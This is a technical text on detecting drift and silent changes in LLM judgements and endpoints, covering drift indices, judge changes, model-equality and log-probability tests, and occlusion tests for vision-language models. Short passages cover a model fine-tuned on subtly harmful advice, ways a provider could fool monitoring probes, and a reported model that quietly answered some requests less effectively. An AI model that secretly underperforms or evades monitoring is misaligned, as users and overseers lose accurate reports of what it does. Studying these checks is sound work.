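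Even a sensitive test can miss a difference that appears only in settings it didn't cover. Kaplan trained one model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with the same model trained only on correct advice. The first model's rate of desired answers about self-interest was 30 points lower with reasoning switched off, but only 1.2 points lower with reasoning switched on, a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

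### Why fixed cut-offs mislead

A common rule of thumb, which du Pisanie and colleagues trace to credit scoring, treats a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more as substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. The analyst's PSI of 0.047 is negligible by either rule, even though the share of "poor" labels rose by half. If a "poor" label triggers an inspection, the city now has to pay for 50% more inspections.

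The rule also uses the same cutoffs for every sample size. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe how to find a critical value by drawing many random samples from the old distribution and computing the PSI of each. For a 70/20/10 split, 5% of 100-item samples would exceed a PSI of about 0.06, and 5% of 1,000-item samples would exceed about 0.006. With 30 items, about one sample in five would exceed 0.1 even though nothing had changed.

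These critical values assume a new sample of items each time. When the photographs are fixed and most get the same label in every run, chance produces much smaller differences, so these critical values would miss real drift. The permutation test avoids this problem because it uses the variation of the actual photographs.

A statistically significant change can still be too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5% in samples of 100,000. The p-value is 0.15%, but hardly anyone would rebuild a scoring model over half a percentage point. The analyst therefore needs two thresholds, one for noise and one for the smallest change that would affect a decision, and should set both before seeing the June labels.

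Frequent checks create another problem. If the analyst ran a test at the 5% level every week, and the weeks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried the common practice of repeating such a test after every new observation, and it gave a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on drift at odds that would be fair if there were none. Without drift, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone looks. (Cheaper methods, such as the single-token test by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, can detect that a model has changed, but not how its judgements have.)

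### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT. On one task, deciding whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

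Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so accuracy was the share of "prime" answers. They also tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". In most cases neither version checked for divisors. GPT-4's default answer had changed, which looked like a loss of ability because the test contained only primes.

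Nearly every judgement had flipped, so a drift index would have correctly shown a huge change here. It was a mistake to read the flips as a decline, because with equal numbers of primes and composites, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% whichever answer it gives.

Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Always answering "composite" would produce the June figure, but the March figure is too high to come from always answering "prime". A new default answer may therefore not explain the whole change. Narayanan and Kapoor's test excluded composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise, and this could be why the March version did so badly on it.

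A similar problem affected the programming task. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed an online judge as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the share rose from 52% to 70%, so the extraction rule that worked in March had made an improvement look like a steep decline.

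Other parts of the study are better evidence of drift. On 1,506 opinion-poll questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice, and answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Subtracting the average of those two rates from 27% leaves about 22 points of change that run-to-run variation can't explain. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points although 27.9% of its answers changed. The researchers don't report how often answers differed between runs of the same version on the exam, so part of that 27.9% may be noise.

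### When the scoring model changes

If a test relies on an LLM judge, a change in the judge can look like drift in the model under test. Suppose the analyst's model writes a paragraph about each photograph and a judge turns the paragraph into a grade. If the average grade falls from 4.0 in March to 3.7 in June, the paragraphs may have become more critical, or the judge may have become stricter.

If the analyst saved the March paragraphs, the current judge can grade them again. An average of 3.7 would mean that the whole drop came from the judge, and an average of 4.0 would suggest that it came from the paragraphs. The judge doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. As Kaplan argues, a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same for both sets of answers, unless the change is of a kind that the judge can't detect.

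Li's method for continuous monitoring mixes in a fixed set of items that people have already graded. The gap between the judge's grades and the human grades on these items can change only if the judge changes. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method identified a change of judge in all 60 runs. If the judge and the product seem to change at about the same time, the method is designed to attribute the change to the judge, because the judge's grades are no longer reliable evidence about the product. A real decline in the product could therefore go unnoticed until someone fixes the judge.

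Switching to a new version of a judge can change more than the average score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three open-weight models on the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave one identical score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the top 30% selected by its predecessor were replaced. It listed proposals' defects slightly better than the older version did, but the defects hardly affected its scores. Because its scores vary so little, it would do very well on a test of agreement between runs.

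Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating the scores if a new judge only shifts the average, rescoring the old items if it changes their order, and not using the judge if its scores have collapsed. They estimate that about 200 calls on items of known quality are enough to tell which of these has happened.

Testing a second model with the same judge is another control. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. They compared their October 2025 results with another project's results from August. Both projects used the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October the ratio was about the reverse. ChatGPT-4o's results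 were roughly the same at both dates, so a change in the judge or the simulated user is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

### Models that have been withdrawn

A later measurement is possible only if the model is still available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* ranked eight open-weight models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt, using data collected between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, about ten weeks later, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight, including the second most consistent. Ten of the 15 models mentioned anywhere in the study were no longer available.

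The August check recorded which models were still available but did not collect a second set of answers to compare. Nobody can now compute a drift index for the four withdrawn models from that provider's service. The study had also described models from two companies as inaccessible, but its software timed out after 60 seconds, which may have cut off models that reason at length before answering. By the time this problem was discovered, the provider had withdrawn those models, so a rerun could not show whether they had been inaccessible.

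The study had saved 293 raw outputs, which could still be used for new analyses. For example, it compared them with the correct structure, which would have been impossible with summary scores alone. The ranking by consistency differed from the ranking by accuracy.

If the provider announces that it will retire the analyst's model, the analyst can run the old model and its replacement on the same photographs in the same week to measure the effect of the switch. The analyst can first repeat the March runs on the old model to see whether it has already drifted.

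## Detecting that the served model has changed

A drift index shows whether judgements have changed, but not whether the endpoint still serves the same model. A model can change without its grades changing, and borderline grades can flip even if the model is the same.

The provider's version information is often missing or hard to interpret. OpenAI's API has a field, system_fingerprint, that is meant to identify the configuration behind a response. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, analysed 69,600 observations of this field, collected over two months and covering six model names. None of the names had a stable enough configuration, including the dated snapshots, which developers choose because they are supposed to stay fixed. A configuration includes the hardware and serving software, so a new fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean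 a new model. An outsider has to test the model's outputs to find out whether its behaviour has changed.

### Comparing whole responses

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples of text from an API with samples from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the published weights on the tester's own machine. Both receive the same prompts with the same settings. For each pair of responses to a prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two sources, a version of a statistic called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), is:

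MMD = (average count within the reference) + (average count within the API) − 2 × (average count between the two)

Suppose two responses from the reference match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the API match at 14, and one from the reference and one from the API match at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sources served the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to 0. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

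The drift index D is a special case, because the formula gives exactly 2D if the tester scores each pair 1 for identical judgements and 0 otherwise. This scoring works for grades but not for long texts at temperature 1, which almost never match exactly, even when they come from the same model. Counting the positions where two texts match gives partial credit, so the test can work with far fewer samples.

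Gao and colleagues tried the test on 25 prompts to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten responses per prompt. The altered models included some with *quantized* weights, stored at lower precision to save memory, and some with a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that makes the text recognisable later. The median chance of detecting an alteration was 77.4%. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

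In summer 2024 the researchers audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its responses differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. Eleven failed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the audited companies, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that Together did not see the results before publication.)

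A large distance between two endpoints didn't always mean a large difference in accuracy. On a set of programming problems, distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap.

For a closed model, the tester has no published weights to compare with. The tester can instead compare with responses saved earlier from the same endpoint, but this can't show whether the endpoint was serving the advertised model when they were saved. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the official API as the reference when it tested three shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing such a test doesn't prove that a reseller's model matches the official one, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

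### Tracking one token's log probabilities

Model equality testing needs hundreds of responses for each check, which is expensive to repeat every hour. Chauvin and colleagues reduced the check to a few one-token responses. Their method, *log probability tracking*, works as follows:

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers that offer this return between 5 and 20 of them.
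2. Repeat this several times at each of two dates, because the log probabilities vary slightly from call to call.
3. Average each token's log probability at each date. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all n tokens:

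S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i(date 1) − ā_i(date 2)|

5. Run a permutation test on S.

If "4" and "3" were the only tokens and the probability of "4" fell from 73% to 55%, the log probability of "4" would fall from −0.31 to −0.60 and that of "3" would rise from −1.31 to −0.80. S would be 0.40.

A prompt containing only the letter "x" can reveal a change in how a model grades buildings, because fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and quantization usually alter nearly all of a model's weights, which shifts its probabilities even on unrelated prompts. Longer prompts were only about one percentage point better.

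To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It takes an open-weight model and produces 58 altered copies, with changes that range from drastic to barely noticeable. Some copies are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, some have random noise added to their weights, and others have 0.1% to 100% of their weights removed. They applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the table, the score is the probability that a method's statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. The cost is for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

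| Method | Score on TinyChange | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the top two scores overlap, so log probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra test, but it costs over 2,000 times less. It was also better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of 0.1% of a model's weights, while model equality testing did so only when about half the weights were removed. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning.

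The researchers then tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. They had no way of knowing when the models had changed, so they used a strict rule that flagged a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, whose users might expect an endpoint to keep serving the named weights.

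None of the suspected changes were at OpenAI. Its 19 endpoints were tracked for a combined 6.9 years, and at the average rate across all providers they would have changed about six times. This is decent evidence that they were steadier than most, but it doesn't rule out small changes. The shift from 73% to 55% in the example above gives an S of 0.40, well below the threshold. Missing such small changes may be why log probability tracking found none at OpenAI while Ristea and Mavroudis found unstable fingerprints there, though the two studies also covered different periods.

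The main practical obstacle is access, since only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints the researchers could reach returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

### Prompts on the border between two tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. The method is to find *border inputs*, prompts for which the model's top two tokens are almost exactly tied, and check whether one of the two stops appearing in the output.

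Border inputs are useful because of how temperature affects a tie. The table shows the top token's probability, calculated with the two-token softmax from earlier, before and after a small change to the model that widens the gap between the two tokens' scores by 0.1.

| Temperature | Tied tokens, before | Tied tokens, after | Gap of 1, before | Gap of 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 75.0% |
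| 0.1 | 50% | 73.1% | 99.995% | 99.998% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 99.995% | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 1, the change is hard to detect on either prompt without thousands of samples. At temperature 0.01, one of the tied tokens almost never appears after the change, while the prompt with one clearly most likely token still gives the same answer.

The general rule follows from the same formula. If a change to the model shifts the gap by a small amount g, the probability p of one token moves by about p(1 − p)g/T. The variance of a single sample is p(1 − p). Squaring the shift and dividing by the variance gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

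SNR² = p(1 − p) g² / T²

For a tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4 at every temperature T, so halving T quadruples SNR², which grows without limit as T approaches 0. For a prompt with a clear favourite, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than T² as T approaches 0, so SNR² falls to 0.

Exact ties between scores are common in practice, though they should be almost impossible because scores could in principle take any value. The ties come from the same rounding and varying server load that cause flips at temperature 0. The prompts on which a model is least repeatable are therefore the best ones for detecting that it has changed.

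Chauvin and colleagues find them by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping any that get more than one answer. They sample up to five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. For each later check, they take only three samples per prompt and compare them with the reference using total variation distance.

Three samples are very few. If two tokens are equally likely, all three samples will be the same a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. With five independent prompts, the chance of this happening on all of them is about 1 in 1,000. As a further safeguard, the researchers counted a change only if the average distance had stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then stayed above it for at least as long. (When one of two tied tokens disappears, the distance is 0.5.)

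Border inputs turned up on 78% of the 131 endpoints tested, which served 78 models. On a larger version of TinyChange, the border-input method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The cheapest form of model equality testing to come close scored 0.88 and cost $67.

In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, and eight of them changed, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the log probability study, possibly because the trial favoured cheap endpoints or used a less strict rule for counting a change. One of the eight changes is publicly confirmed. Together AI's changelog records that on 29 January 2026 it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters.

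The method doesn't suit every model. It failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because this also hides the first output token. GPT-6.2 Astra, which always reasons before it answers, probably has the same problem. Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't let developers lower the temperature. A provider that switched to deterministic serving would also remove much of the variation that the method depends on at temperature 0.

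### Unknown causes and hidden changes

An alarm can show that an endpoint's behavior has changed without identifying the cause. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, monitor endpoints by sending a fixed set of prompts every few hours and comparing embeddings of the short responses. In December 2025 their system reported a change at the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The alarm was therefore correct, even though the model was presumably the same.

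Providers rarely confirm that a model has changed. In the log probability study, Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed dates, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many real changes the method missed.

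Some endpoints vary so much that it hardly makes sense to look for a single change. Leshin and colleagues monitored the open-weight model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct in November 2025. Nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint found a change, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, found none. An endpoint like DeepInfra's has a high noise floor, so a tester collecting judgements may gain more by switching hosts than by monitoring it.

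A provider could also evade the tests. A request for one token in reply to the letter "x" is easy to recognise, and a dishonest provider could answer it with the old model while serving everyone else a cheaper one. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that discovery would damage a provider's reputation more than the undisclosed update itself. Ristea and Mavroudis consider a harder case, where a provider tunes a new configuration to match the old one on the prompts testers are likely to use. Varying the prompts and keeping some secret would make such tuning more difficult.

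A provider can also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) targets this partial substitution by measuring how surprising each response would be if it came from the advertised model. It then adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, such as a slightly different temperature, and counts the responses that are still unusually surprising. This detects odd responses even when they are too few to change the average much.

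A fixed prompt may never trigger a change that depends on what the user asks. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on requests related to frontier AI development. According to the system card published with the model, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the model would answer such requests less effectively, for example because of a modified prompt, instead of handing them to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Requests containing only "x" would not have detected the limits, however many were sent. After criticism, Anthropic made the limits visible. It said that flagged requests would openly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason (Fortune, 2026).

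All three methods, as tested, send only text, so for vision-language models they also can't detect a change in how the provider resizes or compresses images before the model receives them. Such a change could matter a great deal to the planning analyst, since Tan's scores moved by half a point with a change in JPEG quality. Adding a few fixed photographs to the monitoring prompts would let the methods detect it.

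### Faults that the provider missed

Even providers, who have full access to their models, can miss a change. In August 2025, a routing error and a TPU bug that affected Claude overlapped with a third fault. From 25 August, a misconfigured server setting occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user asking a question in English might get a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the answer.

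Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August and finished rolling out its fixes in mid-September. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the routing error had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

Anthropic's postmortem gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so a fault could harm individual answers without lowering the final score much. The bugs had different symptoms and affected platforms at different rates, so together they looked like random degradation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that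 day's load-balancing change, which had made the routing error worse.

An outside monitor might not have done much better at first. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a monitor sending one probe an hour would have had only an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once in a day. Sticky routing would have made that chance less predictable.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of a model, and said that it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. But in spring 2026 it had another series of faults, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces to the software around the model:

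- On 4 March, Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium. Anthropic reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction in the system prompt limited the length of responses, which made the model worse at programming.

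None of these changes affected the API, so a monitor testing the API would have correctly reported no change while Claude Code's users got worse results. Anthropic's own evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing, and a drop of 3% showed up only in a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation.

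InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files from ordinary work and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in that analysis, but the symptoms match closely. Saved outputs from real use can reveal a fault that a fixed probe misses, although the tasks may also have changed over the same period.

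### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is a reason to run the judgement items again, but it is not evidence that the judgements have changed. One alarm in the log probability study came from an endpoint where the text of the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text. A change like that might not affect a street photograph's grade.

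The planning analyst should therefore grade the same 100 photographs again, several times each, and compute the drift index against the March runs. If the index is within the noise floor, the analyst can note the date of the alarm and continue. If it isn't, the analyst should stop combining grades from before and after that date until it is clear how they differ. Repeating the runs a few days later helps distinguish a lasting update from a temporary fault like the routing error.

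Cheap monitoring also narrows down when a change happened. If the photographs were regraded only in March and June, the analyst would know that the model had changed sometime in those three months, and would have to treat every grade in between as suspect. An hourly probe could narrow this to about a day. But a probe can miss changes that affect only some requests, or only images, so the analyst should still regrade the photographs on a regular schedule, even without an alarm.

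## Hiding part of the input and scoring the response

All the tests so far give the model the same input each time. An occlusion test hides part of that input, so the tester has to decide in advance which judgements should change.

In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how far an image classifier's confidence in the correct label fell at each position. This gave a map of the areas the classifier relied on. Feng and colleagues (2018) applied a similar method, *input reduction*, to text. They kept deleting the least important word of a question for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. Often only one or two words were left, and these made no sense to people, but the model remained confident.

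### Where to put the mask

Suppose the planning analyst asks the model whether a photograph shows a boarded-up window, then blacks out the window, and the answer changes from yes to no. The model may have relied on the window, or any black rectangle might have had the same effect. To tell which, the analyst needs to test another copy with a rectangle of the same size over something irrelevant, such as a stretch of road.

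Random masks are easier to make, because nobody has to mark the window, but a change of answer is then harder to interpret.

| What the mask hides | Coherent response | What another response may mean |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant region | The same judgement, with about the same confidence | The model reacts to masks in general |
| The decisive region, with a mask of equal area | A weaker, different or withheld judgement | The model relies on the surroundings, a shortcut or a default answer |
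| Random areas, in growing amounts | The same judgement until too little evidence is left | An early change suggests fragility; no change at all suggests that the picture hardly matters |

A specialist can mark the decisive region, or the tester can find it by experiment. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) made three versions of each of 200 pictures, with a black mask covering about a third of the picture in a different position each time, and had 20 people describe each version. They took the most important region to be the one whose loss changed the descriptions most. Recent models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 gave descriptions of the full pictures that were about as good as the best human ones, but the models sometimes depended on different regions than people did. A region that is decisive for people may therefore not be the one the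 model uses.

### How much to hide, and with what

A small mask may leave part of the window visible, while a large one also hides the area around the window. Trying several sizes shows the size at which the judgement changes. The mask's shape also matters, because a mask that follows the object's outline leaves a silhouette, whereas a rectangle removes the silhouette along with some of the context.

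Testers with an open-weight vision-language model can also remove image tokens, the pieces into which the model converts a picture. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides the picture into a 24 by 24 grid of tokens and removes every token that overlaps the object, sometimes along with a border of neighbouring tokens.

Common fills are black, grey, blur and random noise. An image editor can also paint plausible background over the object, which is called *inpainting*, or replace the object with a different one. The fill can change the correct answer. The boarded-up window might still be there behind a black rectangle, so the best answer is "can't tell". If an editor has painted a plain wall over the window, the best answer is "no". The analyst should write down the expected answer for each fill before running the test.

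In *When Evidence Vanishes*, Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by not assigning a separate correct answer to the masked picture. They measure only whether the model's support for the original answer falls.

Whatever the fill, the mask should change only the evidence, unlike the weather effects in the powerline study.

### Deleting sentences from a text

For text, deleting a sentence is the equivalent of applying a mask. Suppose a model reads a surveyor's report and judges that a building needs urgent repair. The decisive sentence is "The front wall has moved four centimetres since May." The analyst deletes that sentence from one copy of the report and deletes a sentence of similar length about the car park from another copy. A coherent model should rate the repair as less urgent for the first copy only.

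Deleting text leaves no visible gap, so it is more like inpainting part of an image than covering it with a black rectangle. The model can't detect that anything is missing, so the right response is usually a different judgement rather than a refusal. A marker such as "[sentence removed]" would make the gap visible.

Reports often mention the same fact more than once. If a later paragraph recommends props "because of the movement in the front wall", deleting the sentence that first reports the movement removes very little evidence. The analyst has to delete every sentence that conveys the fact, and remove the same total length of text from the control copy. The opposite test, keeping only the decisive sentences, is also useful. The ERASER benchmark (DeYoung and colleagues, 2020) scores both, as *comprehensiveness* (how much support falls when the evidence is removed) and *sufficiency* (how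 much it falls when only the evidence is kept).

### Four working measures

There is no standard index of coherence under occlusion. Several papers from 2026 subtract the effect of an irrelevant mask from the effect of a decisive one, but they apply this to different quantities and use different names:

- Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, use the share of correct answers that change.
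- *MedLVR* (2026) uses the fall in accuracy.
- Lan, Ma and colleagues use the fall in the model's preference for the correct answer.
- *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses the fall in the correct answer's probability. Its control is the most damaging of several blurred areas elsewhere, which makes the test stricter.

The following working definitions cover the same ground:

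- *Retention*, R, is the share of judgements that stay the same when the mask is added.
- The *retention gap* is R(irrelevant mask) − R(decisive mask), for masks of equal area.
- The *decision margin* is m = log P(yes) − log P(no), and the change in margin is m(full input) − m(masked input).
- The *abstention rate* is the share of answers that withhold a judgement, such as "can't tell".

Suppose the analyst has 100 photographs, each with one boarded-up window, and runs three versions of each photograph twice in fresh sessions.

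| Version | Yes | No | Can't tell | Retention | Two runs of this version differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 2% | 0% | – | 4% |
| Irrelevant area black | 94% | 5% | 1% | 92% | 6% |
| Window black | 56% | 30% | 14% | 55% | 14% |

The retention gap is 92 − 55 = 37 points. Some of the flips would have happened without a mask, and the formula for the drift index D can remove them if it compares masked and unmasked inputs instead of two dates. The excess flip rate is 8 − (4 + 6)/2 = 3 points for the irrelevant mask and 45 − (4 + 14)/2 = 36 points for the window mask, so the corrected gap is 36 − 3 = 33 points.

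If the analyst had repeated only the original photographs and subtracted the same 4 points from both flip rates, the gap would have stayed at 37. The masked versions need their own repeats because more photographs are close to a tie when the window is hidden, so their judgements vary more from run to run.

Retention alone, like agreement between runs, makes a model that always gives the same answer look better than it is. Such a model has a retention gap of 0.

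The margin can reveal a change that retention misses. Suppose that for one photograph the probability of "yes" is 95% in the original, 93% with the road hidden and 60% with the window hidden, and "no" takes the rest. At temperature 0 the model answers yes all three times. The margin, however, goes from 2.94 to 2.59 with the road hidden and to 0.41 with the window hidden, so hiding the window lowered it by 2.18 more than hiding the road did. (If the endpoint doesn't return log probabilities, the analyst can estimate them from the share of "yes" answers in many runs at temperature 1.)

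Two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely on this measure. Lan, Ma and colleagues trained two versions of a small model to answer questions about retinal photographs. One version learned to copy a larger model's answers, and the other also learned to lose confidence when the relevant region was hidden. Their accuracy on the original pictures differed by 0.11 percentage points. Hiding the relevant region lowered the margin more than hiding a random region did, by 0.79 in the first version and 2.02 in the second.

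### Masks on chest X-rays

Lotfinia and colleagues used 452 chest X-rays, each showing a finding, such as pneumonia, that radiologists had marked with a box. The question was whether the finding was present. The researchers blacked out either the box or an irrelevant area of the same size. They tried two places for the irrelevant mask, the corner farthest from the box and an anatomically matched position, usually the same spot on the other side of the chest. The table gives retention among answers that were correct at first.

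| Model | Box hidden | Corner hidden | Matched area hidden | Gap (corner) | Gap (matched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 66.5% | 94.4% | 84.7% | 27.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 70.2% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 27.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.5% | 90.2% | 86.5% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

(Some gaps differ slightly from the difference between the columns because a few masked pictures got no usable answer.)

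LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Every X-ray in this set showed the finding, so the model looked both accurate and stable, and only the gap of 0 indicated a problem.

For the other three models, the size of the gap depended on where the control mask went. A corner of an X-ray contains little, so hiding it is an easy test. Hiding the matched position may be too hard a test, because a disease can affect both lungs and the "irrelevant" mask may then cover real evidence. Retention under the matched mask was lowest for oedema (fluid in the lungs), at 42% to 67%. A fair estimate of the gap probably lies between the two columns.

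The masks for the marked region were also incomplete in 176 cases, where the same finding had more than one box and only one was blacked out. In the 276 cases with a single box, Gemma-4-26B changed 38% of its answers, compared with 30% across all cases, but Qwen3-VL-32B changed only 13%, compared with 17.5%. Evidence left visible in the other boxes therefore can't explain why Qwen3-VL-32B kept so many of its answers.

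### Masked and replaced objects

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight vision-language models, mainly on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a photograph contains a given object, such as a baseball glove. They first deleted image tokens at random. With 75% of the tokens deleted, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with 25% of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

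This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models ignore the picture. In a grid of 576 tokens, an object that covers 5% of the picture takes up about 29 tokens, and deleting 75% of all tokens at random still leaves about seven of those. When the researchers blacked out a single area covering three quarters of the picture, the same two models' accuracy fell by 18 percentage points.

Accuracy also understates how much the answers changed. Half of the questions are about objects that aren't in the photograph, so "no" remains correct for them even when part of the photograph is hidden. In a version of the test that offered "unknown" as a third answer, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 77% when three quarters of the picture was black. It fell from 95% to 58% on present objects, but only from 99% to 96% on absent ones. Many of the new "no" answers about present objects were reasonable,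 since the black area covered some of those objects.

The researchers then used software to find the outline of the object itself and made three altered versions of each photograph. They blacked out the object's pixels in the first, put a black box over the object and its immediate surroundings in the second, and replaced the object with a different one drawn by Gemini 3 in the third. After checks by hand, 117 photographs remained. The table shows how often each model answered that the original object was present.

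| Model | Original | Object's pixels black | Whole box black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 94% | 67% | 46% | – |

The 94% for Qwen3-VL-8B is the most striking number and one of the hardest to interpret. A black shape with the outline of a glove, at the end of a baseball player's arm, is good evidence of a glove. The last column is more convincing. Nothing is hidden there, the correct answer is "no", and the models still said yes 27% to 63% of the time. (With 117 photographs, each of these figures is uncertain by about nine points either way.)

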